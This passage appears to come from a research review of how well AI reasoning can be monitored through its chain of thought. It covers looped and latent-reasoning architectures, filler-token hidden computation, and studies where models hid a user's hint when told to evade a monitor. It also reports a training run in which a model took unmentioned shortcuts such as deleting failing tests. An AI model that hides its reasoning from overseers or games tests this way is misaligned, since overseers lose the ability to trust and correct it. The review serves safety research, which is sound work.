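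Finally, a model might try more things at once. To find a factor of 391, it could test 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19 in parallel and keep 17, which divides it evenly. Greenblatt's experiments are the best evidence for this. Filler tokens helped Gemini 3 Pro with the harder of Leo Gao's questions without giving it more layers, so the model evidently had enough depth to answer and could use the extra tokens to compute more in parallel.

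OpenAI has suggested a more general explanation, which covers parts of all these. A model with more parameters does more computation per token, so it has more opportunity to reason in its activations. If the trend Redwood Research found in open-weight models holds, most of this extra computation would be parallel. A hundredfold increase in training compute would give a model about ten times as many parameters but make it only about 1.8 times as deep. If closed models have grown the same way, their added size has given them far more room for knowledge and parallel attempts than for longer chains of reasoning.

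The experiments on small networks, filler tokens and separate hops show that each mechanism is possible, and that current models use parallel computation. None was designed to track perplexity, so they can't show how much each mechanism contributes when a model's perplexity falls.

### Whether perplexity is the cause

draganover begins by describing perplexity and no-CoT capability as strongly correlated, and goes on to write that improvements in one "consistently lead to" increases in the other. The second claim is stronger. Perplexity is a score, and a developer can lower it by making the model larger, training it for longer, choosing better text or changing the architecture. Perhaps all of these improve unwritten reasoning, or perhaps only some do. If only some do, a developer could get the same perplexity by other means and keep more of the reasoning in text.

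Model size is the obvious alternative explanation, since larger models do more computation per token. The clearest test would take a small model trained on a lot of text and a large model trained on less, both with the same perplexity, and compare what they can do without writing. If perplexity is what matters, they should do about equally well, but if computation per token is what matters, the larger one should do better.

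OpenAI came close to testing this in its 2025 evaluations, when it trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100 and gave them all the same reinforcement learning. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. This fits the idea that large models do more of their reasoning in their activations. But the larger models were deeper as well as wider and had used more compute, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of perplexity. The smaller model may also have been easier to monitor because it wrote more, since OpenAI found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one noticeably didn't fit the pattern of the others.

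Training data could also produce a misleading correlation. Recent models may have seen more code, which would help them predict code, and more mathematics problems with short answers, which would help them on tests that demand a short answer. These changes would not necessarily make them better at silent reasoning in general. The philosopher Toby Ord criticised OpenAI's chart on similar grounds, because it measures code and newer models learn from a larger share of code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested this objection with 19 open-weight reasoning models. He measured their perplexity on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, using only material that appeared after the models' training data ended. The three scores correlated strongly, and his main result barely changed whichever he used. These findings weaken the objection, though they don't rule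 out that OpenAI's own data shifted more sharply.

Ivanov's main question was whether models improve even when their perplexity doesn't. The answer bears on proposals to limit AI development by capping perplexity, but it is useful here too. He fitted an equation of the form

capability = *a* + *b* × log-perplexity + *c* × release date

where capability is a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. He adjusted the perplexities for differences in how models divide text into tokens. The equation accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. The value of *c* was 6.9 points a year, so if two models had the same perplexity and one came out a year later, the later one would score about 6.9 points higher. The best open-weight reasoning models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, about twice as fast. Ivanov's estimate of the ratio is 52%, with a range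 of 35% to 75%.

These models were free to write out their reasoning, so the result concerns their general ability, but it does show that ability can improve a lot while perplexity stays the same. If newer post-training methods also help models answer immediately, no-CoT capability would improve with later release dates as well as with lower perplexity, and a chart that left out release date would overstate the effect of perplexity. Conversely, a developer that stopped training its models to answer immediately might lower their no-CoT scores without removing the underlying ability. Ivanov's equation leaves out size, even though his models ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, so it can't settle the question of size either. Fitting the same equation to no-CoT time horizons, with parameter count added, would be much more informative than a simple correlation.

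Comparing OpenAI's own models would be another test. Mowshowitz reads the company's chart as showing little improvement in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart, and a large improvement since GPT-5.3. The exception is GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, which scored about the same as the much later GPT-5.5. If perplexity determines what a model can do without writing, GPT-4.5 should beat the newer GPT-5.2 when both must answer immediately, and it should roughly equal GPT-5.5. If newer data and training methods matter more, GPT-5.2 should beat GPT-4.5. Even if GPT-4.5 beat GPT-5.2, the cause could be either its perplexity or its size.

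Using the chart in this way depends on its shape being accurate, and there are some doubts about that. Two models can give a line of code the same probability but have different perplexities, because perplexity is based on the average loss per token. If the line has a total loss of 12, a model that splits it into eight tokens has an average loss of 1.5 and a perplexity of about 4.5, while a model that splits it into six has an average loss of 2 and a perplexity of about 7.4. OpenAI switched to a larger vocabulary with GPT-4o, which tends to mean fewer and longer tokens, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If it doesn't, GPT-4o and later models look worse than they should compared with GPT-4, and some of the flat stretch comes from the change in vocabulary. Ord suspects that the shape of the whole curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts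 this but accepts that it is possible, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had only a small amount of held-out data.

The connection between better pretraining and better reasoning without written steps is probably more than a coincidence. Pretraining consists of predicting each token in one pass, so it would be odd if a model got much better at that without getting better at working things out in one pass. It is much less certain that every way of lowering perplexity has the same effect, or that the relationship in OpenAI's models holds for models from other developers. The effect of architecture is also hard to separate from the effect of lower perplexity, since developers often adopt a new design because it lowers perplexity.

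### Whether harder tasks make up for it

Suppose a model can handle two-minute problems without writing and two-hour problems with it. A few years later, its successor can handle eight-minute problems without writing and sixteen-hour problems with it. The problems it can handle without writing are four times as long, but people now give it work that is eight times as long, so it depends on written reasoning for a larger share of its work than its predecessor did.

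Mowshowitz thinks nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models, which made written reasoning more important. Pretraining has since begun to contribute again. If Cotra, Denain and Cunningham are right about how sharply progress has sped up since early 2026, models' capability without written reasoning could now be rising much faster than when researchers first proposed relying on reading the chain of thought.

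For an overseer, though, what a model can leave out of its written reasoning matters more than how much of the task it writes down. Deciding not to mention a failed test takes the same few steps in a week-long project as in a ten-minute one, so harder tasks don't protect against this kind of brief misconduct.

Long tasks also give a model more chances to reveal a hidden aim. Suppose a model pursues one over 300 steps, with a 1% chance at each step of writing something revealing. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one revealing remark is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If better pretraining cuts the chance at each step to 0.1%, the overall chance drops to about 26%, and the task would have to be ten times as long to bring it back to 95%. In practice the steps aren't independent, since a model that has learned to leave out one kind of remark will probably leave it out every time.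 But the arithmetic shows that whether monitoring gets better or worse depends on how fast tasks are getting longer and how fast models are losing the need to write.

The UK AI Security Institute has been following the second of these in its pre-release tests of models. The institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers increasingly use models as agents on long tasks with many steps. Some properties that make models monitorable have weakened faster than the institute expected when it warned of the problem in May 2026. The institute tracks several properties at once, so its results can't show how much of the decline comes from better pretraining.

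## The view that architecture and training choices are the main threat

Better pretraining lets a model use its layers more fully. A developer can also redesign the model to compute for much longer before it writes anything, or train it in a way that makes its writing less informative. Redwood Research is especially concerned about some redesigns because they would deepen a model far more than ordinary scaling does.

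On this view, developers lose readable reasoning mostly through their own decisions. They can build a model that reasons in its activations, so a monitor has no written reasoning to read. They can also put pressure on the text during training, which may leave the reasoning there but garbled or misleading. A better monitor might make sense of distorted reasoning, but it can't recover reasoning that the model never wrote. Redwood's measure of serial depth covers only reasoning that is missing from the text.

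### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built one with 3.5 billion parameters and eight layers. It produces each token as follows:

1. Two opening layers turn the text so far into lists of numbers.
2. The model sets up a working state, which starts out as random numbers.
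3. Four middle layers combine the working state with the output of the opening layers and produce a new working state.
4. The model repeats step 3 as often as its operator chooses, using the latest working state each time.
5. Two closing layers convert the final working state into probabilities for the next token.

With 32 repetitions, the computation runs through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores only eight. Geiping and colleagues varied the number of repetitions at random during training so that the model would work with few or many. They needed three attempts to train it. In the second, the model learned to ignore its working state, and it predicted text no better after 32 repetitions than after one.

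The finished model solved none of the GSM8K math problems with one repetition and 35% to 42% with 32, depending on how strictly the answers were marked. It could also write out its steps in this test, so the repetitions added to written reasoning rather than replacing it. Easier tasks needed fewer repetitions. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, the model came close to its best score after eight.

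For comparison, Geiping and colleagues trained a twin that ran the middle layers only once. After 180 billion tokens of training text, the twin solved about 2% of the GSM8K problems and the looped model solved 9% to 10%. But the looped model ran about 16 times as many layers per token, so the comparison shows that looping helps, not that it beats using the same computation in a larger ordinary model.

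### Feeding activations back in

A looped transformer still writes a token after each series of loops. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called Coconut that lets a model take reasoning steps without writing tokens. An ordinary model converts the list of numbers from its last layer into a token, then converts that token into a new list for its first layer. A model using Coconut skips both conversions and uses the last layer's list directly as its next input. After a fixed number of these hidden steps, it switches back to text and answers.

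A pretrained model has never received its own activations as input, so it has to learn to use them. Hao and colleagues started training with ordinary written solutions, then replaced the first written step with hidden ones, then the first two, and so on. They scored the model only on the remaining text, so nothing in the training pushed a hidden step to mean the same as the words it replaced.

One test used logic puzzles about invented categories, with rules such as "every yumpus is a rempus". In one puzzle, the model could start with any of four categories. After one hidden step, it gave its top choice a probability of only 0.33. After a second step, it gave 0.87 to a category that it could reach only through one of the other three. A model that reasoned in words would have had to name one category at the start, and might have been stuck with a bad choice.

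Hao and colleagues used GPT-2, a small model that was already five years old. On the puzzles, Coconut scored 97.0%, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning. Most of that gain came from the training schedule, since the model still scored 95.5% when Hao and colleagues removed the written steps in the same gradual way and put nothing in their place. The hidden steps made more difference on GSM8K, where Coconut scored 34.1% and the model with nothing in place of the written steps scored 21.6%, but written reasoning did better than both, at 42.9%. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) has since reproduced Coconut on newer models with about one and four billion parameters, which are still very small by current standards.

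### Reasoning in invented tokens

A developer can also train a model to write out its reasoning in tokens that have no ordinary meaning. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) added 64 new tokens to a model's vocabulary and trained it to reason in strings of up to 128 of them. Where an ordinary chain of thought might say that a car covers the distance *d* in *d*/60 hours, this model writes something like "C AE F A BB D", then answers in plain English.

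The new tokens are useless at first, so Ramji and colleagues alternated between two kinds of training. In the first, they gave the model a question, a written solution, a string of new tokens and the answer, but blocked it from looking at the written solution while it predicted the answer. Anything it needed from the solution had to pass through the new tokens. In the second, they removed the written solution, and the model learned to produce the tokens from the question alone. After three rounds, they used reinforcement learning to favour strings that led to good answers.

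On MATH-500, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 90.8% when it reasoned in invented tokens, and it produced 144 tokens per problem, including its answer. With written reasoning it scored 92.6% and produced 1,671. Shuffling the order of the invented tokens cut the score by about eight points, so they were more than padding.

The method did not remove written reasoning from harder problems. On the 2025 AIME competition, the model scored 24.4%, close to the 25.6% it reached with written reasoning, but it produced 3,438 tokens per problem. At most 128 of those were invented tokens, so the other 3,300 or so must have been ordinary text in the answer, where the model presumably did much of its reasoning.

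### What each design does to serial depth

Serial depth, the longest chain of computation between readable steps, puts these designs on one scale. The figures below are for a model with 60 layers and count layers instead of Redwood's smaller units:

| Design | What the model feeds back into its first layer | Layers between readable steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Readable tokens | 60 |
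| All layers run twice | Activations, once per token | 120 |
| 128 invented tokens | Tokens with no human meaning | About 7,700 |
| 1,000 hidden steps, as in Coconut | Activations, at every step | About 60,000 |

The threat from looping depends on the number of loops. A 60-layer model that runs its layers twice is only as deep as an ordinary 120-layer model. But a single extra loop can double a model's depth, which would take years of ordinary scaling. Coconut's method has no natural limit, since a second thousand hidden steps would be as easy to add as the first.

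Two models can reason to the same depth but carry very different amounts of information from one step to the next. A token chosen from a set of 64 invented ones can carry six bits from the last layer back to the first. A list of 8,192 numbers, at 16 bits each, can hold about 131,000 bits. A model probably can't use all of that, but a hundred Coconut-style steps should still allow much richer reasoning than a hundred invented tokens.

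Some designs add depth in less obvious ways. A model could store activations as memories and read them back in a later session, or a group of agents could send each other activations instead of messages. Redwood would count the longest chain of such exchanges toward the total depth. Geiping and colleagues also found that their model could start each token from the previous token's final working state, which saved one or two repetitions per token. The gain in speed is minor, but carrying the state forward joins the separate loops into one unwritten chain as long as the text.

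### Why developers might want them

Written reasoning is slow and expensive because the model produces it one token at a time. Ramji and colleagues' method cut the number of tokens on MATH-500 by a factor of 11.6, which could make a model faster and cheaper to run. It could also make reinforcement learning cheaper, since a developer has to generate huge numbers of attempts for the model to learn from.

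Looping also saves space in the context, the text that a model can take into account at once. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) points out that extra loops take up no context, whereas written reasoning takes up more the longer it gets. A looped model also does more computation with fewer parameters, so chips have less data to exchange during training. Geiping and colleagues add that a looped model needs no specially written solutions to learn from. They also hope it can capture kinds of thinking that are hard to put into words, such as spatial reasoning.

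*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes, however, that every loop adds a delay, and that in standard implementations the memory used for earlier text grows with the number of loops. Geiping and colleagues' model was small, but training it took about as much computation per token as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. It only roughly matched OLMo-7B, an early 7-billion-parameter model, on most general benchmarks, though it did much better at mathematics. Coconut is awkward to train because each hidden step must wait for the previous one. For now, these drawbacks give developers some reason to keep having models reason in text, but engineers are working to reduce them.

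### Whether looping makes models harder to monitor

A deeper model has more room for unwritten reasoning, but it may not use that room to hide anything. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, October 2026) tested this on two small reasoning models from ByteDance's Ouro family, which normally run all their layers four times but can run them more often without retraining. Comparing the same model at four, six and eight loops removes the differences in training data and size that complicate most comparisons between models.

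Wang and colleagues gave the models eight kinds of task. In five, the prompt included the right answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, it contained a condition that should affect the answer. Another language model then read the written reasoning and judged whether it openly relied on this information. The researchers also ran two stress tests, telling the models to conceal what had influenced them or to evade a monitor.

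The scoring allows for the possibility that a model may not need the hint. If a model gets a question right 40% of the time without the hint and 80% of the time with it, the hint explains at least half of its correct answers. A monitor should then flag 50 of every 100 correct answers, so one that flags 30 scores 60%. Scores can't go above 100%.

When told to conceal the guess, the smaller model, with 1.4 billion parameters, became harder to monitor on three kinds of task as the loops increased from four to eight:

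| Task | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

On the other five kinds of task, the scores hardly changed or showed no clear pattern. In one logic puzzle, the model had to work out which student had written which chapter of a philosophy book. At four loops, it kept returning to the user's guess and wrote about how to reach that answer without relying on the guess. At six loops, it mostly used the guess to check its own work. At eight, it gave the same answer without mentioning the guess.

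Wang and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. The models did not write less with more loops, and changes in accuracy did not match changes in monitorability. Average accuracy under this stress test barely moved, from 66.7% to 67.2% for the smaller model, so the extra loops evidently did not help the model solve much more. This makes the result harder to interpret. The extra loops may have made the model better at following the instruction to conceal, or they may have disturbed a model that normally runs with four loops. The logic test had only 50 questions, with four attempts at each, so its exact figures are uncertain.

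Wang and colleagues also compared another looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. Under the instruction to conceal, Nanbeige averaged 78.8% and the ordinary models ranged from 66.2% to 79.3%, so looping had not made it unusually hard to monitor. But Nanbeige runs its 22 layers only twice, which makes it no deeper than many ordinary models. The experiments with Ouro are better evidence about depth, and they suggest extra loops can reduce monitorability on some tasks when a model is trying to hide something. Nobody has run the same test on a large looped model that has learned to rely on its loops through extensive reinforcement learning.

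### When training changes the text

A model with an ordinary architecture can also become harder to read if its developer rewards or penalises what it writes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalised the model for taking shortcuts and mistakenly applied the penalty to its written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

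For example, suppose a model has to make a program pass its tests, and it can either repair the program or delete the test that fails. If it writes "I'll just delete the test", it incurs the penalty. Repairing the program avoids the penalty, but so does deleting the test without comment, which may be much less work. Reinforcement learning makes any successful attempt more likely, and a penalty on the text applies to neither an honest repair nor a silent deletion. Google cites the episode as a reason for its policy of not penalising what models write in their reasoning.

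The 36.4% could include both kinds of loss. In some cases the model may have decided on the shortcut in its activations and written nothing about it. In others it may have written a harmless-sounding justification, which a monitor has a chance of catching because it may not match what the model then does. If the model wrote nothing about the shortcut, the monitor can only examine the action itself.

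Developers can also change the reasoning without scoring it. Reinforcement learning usually adjusts the probability of every token in an attempt, including the reasoning that led to the answer. In Ramji and colleagues' experiment, for example, another model scored the outputs, and one of the 64 invented tokens became far more common than the rest as training went on. The same could happen with ordinary words. If a grader marks down answers that mention deleting a test, reasoning that doesn't mention the deletion may lead to acceptable answers more often, and training would then favour it. The same weights also produce both the reasoning and the answer, so a model that learns to leave something out of one could start leaving it out of the other.

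Training that scores only outcomes can make a model's reasoning hard to read, even when the model isn't concealing anything. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* examined models trained this way and found that DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsense phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning before giving coherent answers. The reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models was more legible, so training a model to reason doesn't inevitably make its reasoning illegible. The models differ in too many ways to tell which of their developers' choices explain this gap.

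Pressure on the reasoning does not always make it harder to read, either. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* describes earlier experiments as inconsistent, since some models learned to hide their reasoning while others remained readable. A plausible explanation is that the effect depends on how much reward a model loses by complying. If a developer penalises switching between languages, the model loses little, because it can do the same reasoning in English. If the developer penalises any mention of a shortcut that increases reward, the model can avoid the penalty by dropping either the shortcut or the mention, and dropping the mention loses less reward. Tests can catch some of the resulting damage. Guan and colleagues found that their tests could detect simple models deliberately trained to obscure their reasoning.

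### How well models control what they write

A model could also distort its reasoning deliberately, without being trained to, if it had enough control over what it wrote. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested for that control in March 2026, using 13 models and more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined a question from an existing benchmark with an instruction about how to write the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words related to the problem.

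The best model followed the instruction 15.4% of the time and the worst 0.1%. The models often interpreted the instruction correctly and noted in their reasoning that they were failing, but kept failing. Telling them they were being monitored raised the scores by at most four percentage points, according to *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, a post about the same study. Models had less control over their reasoning on harder tasks and when they needed to write it out to get the answer right. That fits the argument that a model has little control over text it is using as working memory.

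Training made a large difference here too. The score of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics. This training rewards correct answers, not following style instructions while thinking, so the model may simply have learned to ignore those instructions. Other tasks and rewards could have the opposite effect.

OpenAI acknowledges that following an instruction about lowercase letters is only a proxy for hiding a harmful goal. The proxy could overestimate or underestimate the danger. It would underestimate it if a model couldn't keep up a strange style for thousands of words but could leave out one fact. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, small models sometimes concealed the user's guess when told to.

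### Whether capability would do the same more slowly

Developers could avoid all of these choices and still lose readable reasoning. Guan and colleagues warn that monitorability may be fragile under continued scaling as well as under new training methods. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which more capable models tended to be less monitorable. If that trend continues, an ordinary transformer will eventually do in one pass much of what it now writes down, and a ban on new architectures would only delay the loss. The delay might be short, because current models seem to do much less reasoning in one pass than their layers would allow.

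The two causes are also hard to tell apart. When Geiping and colleagues ran their finished model with more repetitions, it predicted text better, although its weights were the same. Introducing looping would therefore lower a model's perplexity, and outsiders who saw only the perplexity might conclude that better pretraining had reduced the model's need to write out its reasoning. Even the developer's own staff would need to compare looped and ordinary models with the same perplexity to know which change was responsible.

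The choice of architecture probably matters least for brief misconduct, because an ordinary model can already do that much reasoning without writing it down. The developer's best protection in that case is to avoid training the model to leave its reasoning unwritten. Architecture matters more for a plan with hundreds of steps, each depending on the last. An ordinary transformer, however good its pretraining, would have to write down much of that plan unless it found a shortcut, but a model that feeds its activations back into itself could work through the whole plan without writing anything.

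## How much models can do without writing anything down

An ordinary transformer can't work through hundreds of dependent steps without writing them down, but it may manage a few. Researchers measure how many by giving it problems and making it answer immediately.

### Forcing an immediate answer

Many providers let users switch reasoning off, but the model may still write a few lines of working before its answer. To prevent this, a tester tells the model to give only the answer and shows it about ten solved problems, called few-shot examples, with just a number after each question. If the provider allows it, the tester also starts the model's reply with "Answer:" and lets the model continue from there. This is called prefilling, and it makes the model very likely to produce a number next.

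*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, December 2025) tested models this way on 907 mostly easy competition problems. About 600 came from MATHCOUNTS, a US competition for middle-school students, and most of the others came from obscure Hungarian high-school contests. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of the 907 problems when it had to answer immediately, and 90.6% when it had 12,000 tokens for written reasoning. The second score might have been slightly higher with a perfect answer key, since Greenblatt suspects that more than 2% of the recorded answers are wrong.

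Writing doubled the score, but Opus 4.5 could solve some nontrivial problems without it. One was to count the ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs. The first tentacle has seven possible partners, the next free one has five, then three, then one, which gives 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105. Opus 4.5 got this right when the prompt repeated the question five times, which helps it slightly. Under the same conditions, it couldn't work out how many three-digit palindromes are multiples of 11 (there are eight), although the two problems should take a person about the same time.

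To convert scores like these into a time horizon, a tester needs to know how long each problem takes people. Greenblatt had Opus 4.5, with its reasoning switched on, estimate this for a typical student who qualifies for the AIME. He then fitted a curve relating a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the solving time, a method METR had developed for longer tasks. The horizon is the solving time at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems with estimated times of three to four minutes. In a follow-up post, he put its horizon at about 3.5 minutes and estimated that the horizon had been doubling roughly every nine months.

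### Doubts about the time horizon

Opus 4.5 estimated how long students would need for these problems, and no students were timed. If it overestimated every solving time by a factor of two, its real horizon would be under two minutes, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grows with difficulty would change the doubling time too. If the time people actually need rises by only half whenever the estimate doubles, an apparent doubling time of nine months is really about 15 months. Opus 4.5 was also tested on these problems itself. If it rated a problem as quick because it could solve it easily, the estimates partly reflect what is hard for Opus 4.5 rather than for students.

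Models may also have seen the problems before. Greenblatt first tried better-known collections, including the MATH benchmark and past AIME papers. Opus 4.5 immediately answered 80% to 90% of those problems correctly, and its success rate seemed unrelated to their difficulty. A model that works out its answers should do worse on harder problems, so Opus 4.5 had probably memorised many of these. The MATH-500 problems used by He and colleagues come from the MATH benchmark, so memorisation may have raised some of their scores too.

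On the 907 problems, by contrast, Opus 4.5's success rate fell smoothly as the estimated difficulty rose. Greenblatt still guesses that most of the problems appear in the training data, though probably not next to their answers. About 40 came from a competition held after the training data ended. He saw no large difference between those and the rest, but 40 problems are too few to reveal a modest amount of memorisation.

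Randomly generated problems avoid this difficulty. Greenblatt also had a program write 3,000 arithmetic expressions, each with five to seven operations on whole numbers from −99 to 99. It is very unlikely that anyone had written these expressions down before. Opus 4.5 answered about 46% of them correctly without writing out any steps, so it can do several steps of calculation in its activations, whatever the correct estimate in minutes is for the competition problems.

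### Tokens that carry no information

Opus 4.5 did better with filler tokens before its answer. When Greenblatt put the word "Filler" and the numbers from 1 to 300 after each competition problem, the model's score rose from 45% to 51% (p = 4 × 10⁻⁷). Repeating the problem five times worked equally well. On the generated arithmetic problems, including the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler raised the score from 47% to 59%.

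Earlier models seemed unable to do this. As Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) recount in *Reading Between the Dots*, Lanham and colleagues replaced models' written reasoning with dots in 2023 and found no benefit. In 2024 Pfau and colleagues showed that small transformers could learn to use filler, but only with training designed for it. As far as anyone outside the companies knows, the models in Greenblatt's tests had no such training. The earliest model to improve was Claude Opus 3, from early 2024, which rose from 19.2% to 21.9% when the prompt repeated the problem. Greenblatt had no filler results for it. With 21 models in the comparison, a gain that small could be luck, but the next models in the series improved by four to five points, which was almost certainly not luck. The ability had therefore existed for well over a year before anyone reported it.

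A reader of his post suggested a more mundane explanation, that the model takes the filler as a sign that the question deserves a careful answer. Greenblatt tested this by telling Opus 4.5 that filler would follow and then leaving it out. It scored 45.8%, almost the same as when the prompt didn't mention filler. When he included the filler but called it "distractor tokens", it scored 51.1%, so the improvement evidently came from the tokens rather than from how the prompt described them.

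Filler lets a model do more in parallel but adds no layers. Repeating the problem may also help by letting the model process the first sentence with access to the last. It lacks that access the first time through because it can look only at earlier tokens. Greenblatt finds that repeats lengthen the horizon of models able to use them by only about 0.4 doublings, or a factor of 1.3. If horizons double every nine months, that equals three or four months of progress.

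The gains might also be mostly limited to arithmetic, which would make them less worrying, since multiplying faster doesn't help a model deceive anyone. Greenblatt couldn't rule this out. Filler also helped with word problems, but it could have done so just by preventing multiplication mistakes in problems the model already understood. Brauer and colleagues have since tried questions with almost no arithmetic, such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana (Chandigarh, so "h"). On these, dots raised the score of DeepSeek V3, a large open-weight Chinese model, from 61% to 70%. The biggest gain was still in mathematics, where DeepSeek V3 went from 31% to 61% on short chains of equations such as "ab = 51; da = 2ab − 21".

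Filler doesn't help every model and can lower scores. Gemini 3 Pro's score on the generated arithmetic problems fell from 53% to 32% when Greenblatt added filler, although repeating the problem raised it to 68%.

### A comparison of 13 models

The largest comparison is by Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. They gave 13 models generated arithmetic like Greenblatt's, and multiplications of two four-digit numbers, with and without the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. These are some of the results:

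| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7% | 91.7% | 65.7% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
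| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | 14.1% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

The asterisks mark models whose providers don't allow prefilling. Baherwani and colleagues report 13 points as the largest gain from filler, although Opus 4.6 appears to gain 30 on arithmetic. They don't count the larger figure because, without prefilling, Opus 4.6 often ignored its instructions and wrote out its reasoning, and they discarded those replies. A model is more likely to write out its reasoning on a hard problem, so the remaining replies are mostly to easy ones.

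Discarding replies that contain written reasoning can greatly inflate a model's score. Suppose a model can answer 80% of 500 easy problems and 10% of 500 hard ones without writing out reasoning, for a true score of 45%. If it writes out reasoning anyway for 20% of the easy problems and 90% of the hard ones, and the tester discards those replies, 400 easy problems and 50 hard ones remain. The model gets 325 of these 450 right and scores 72%.

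Opus 4.5 also wrote reasoning when asked to write its own filler. It did so in about 60% of its replies and scored 67.4% on the others. Its provider allows prefilling, so Baherwani and colleagues could test how much this mattered by also supplying the word "Answer:". Opus 4.5 then almost never wrote reasoning, and it scored 58.3%, which is 12.5 points above its score without filler. The figure of 13 probably comes from this difference. Opus 4.6 wrote reasoning in about 90% of its replies, so its score of 91.7% is based on roughly a tenth of the problems.

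GPT-5.5 also has an asterisk, but its narrow margin of error implies that the testers kept most of its 1,000 answers, so selection can't explain its score of 99.8%. If it was answering without reasoning, it solved in one pass nearly all of the problems, most of which GPT-5.2 got wrong. But it may have done some reasoning that the provider's interface didn't report. Baherwani and colleagues could not control how providers ran the models, which can affect scores considerably. Qwen3.5-397B, for example, scored 90.6% on multiplication when they ran it themselves and 99.3% on the same problems through a commercial service. They therefore advise against using their results to rank models.

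Nearly all of the 17 kinds of filler tested, including prime numbers, animals, US states and random characters, helped Opus 4.5. With Qwen3-235B, the kinds that did best when the prompt contained no solved examples did worst when it contained ten. Lists of animals made Qwen3.5-397B drop the short answer format and ramble, and its multiplication score fell from 90.6% to almost zero. Filler can evidently change how a model behaves as well as how much it computes, so a change in score doesn't by itself prove hidden reasoning.

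### What happens at the filler positions

Researchers can look for more direct evidence in open-weight models, whose activations anyone can examine. Brauer and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 questions such as the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon (74 + 6 = 80), followed by ten dots. They converted the activations at each dot into the number the model would have produced if it had stopped there. The first atomic number tended to appear at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both atomic numbers usually still appeared, but the sum was missing.

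A number can be present in the activations without affecting the answer, so they tested that separately, with questions that add a fixed number to a remembered fact:

1. They ran the model on one question, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93 (35 + 93 = 128).
2. They ran it on another with the same second number, such as Tesla's age at death plus 93 (86 + 93 = 179).
3. They ran the first question again, but replaced what the model had stored at the dots with what it had stored there for the second.
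4. They checked whether the answer moved from 128 towards 179.

With 100 dots, the second question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates. In 13% of cases the model gave that answer outright. So the model does use what it computes at the dots, but it must also get a lot from elsewhere, or it would have switched more often. Brauer and colleagues got similar results on the equations, where the model has to calculate the hidden value and can't just remember it.

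Baherwani and colleagues examined the activations inside Qwen3-235B, with less clear results. The model had to count the variables in a piece of code. Using a list of animals as filler helped it a lot, while Fibonacci numbers helped little. The researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict the right answer from the activations at the filler positions. At layer 75 of the model's 94, the probes were right 70% of the time with animals, 55% with Fibonacci numbers and 56% with no filler, compared with 20% for guessing. The activations therefore contained more information about the answer when the filler was animals, but this doesn't show that the model used it.

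They then copied activations from the animal list into a run with Fibonacci numbers. Copying them at any of the first 30 or so layers recovered over 90% of the difference in score, while copying at layer 70 or later recovered none. The result for the earliest layers is expected, because replacing the activations there is almost the same as replacing the words. The failure at later layers is more informative, because it means the model had presumably already taken what it would use from the filler by layer 70.

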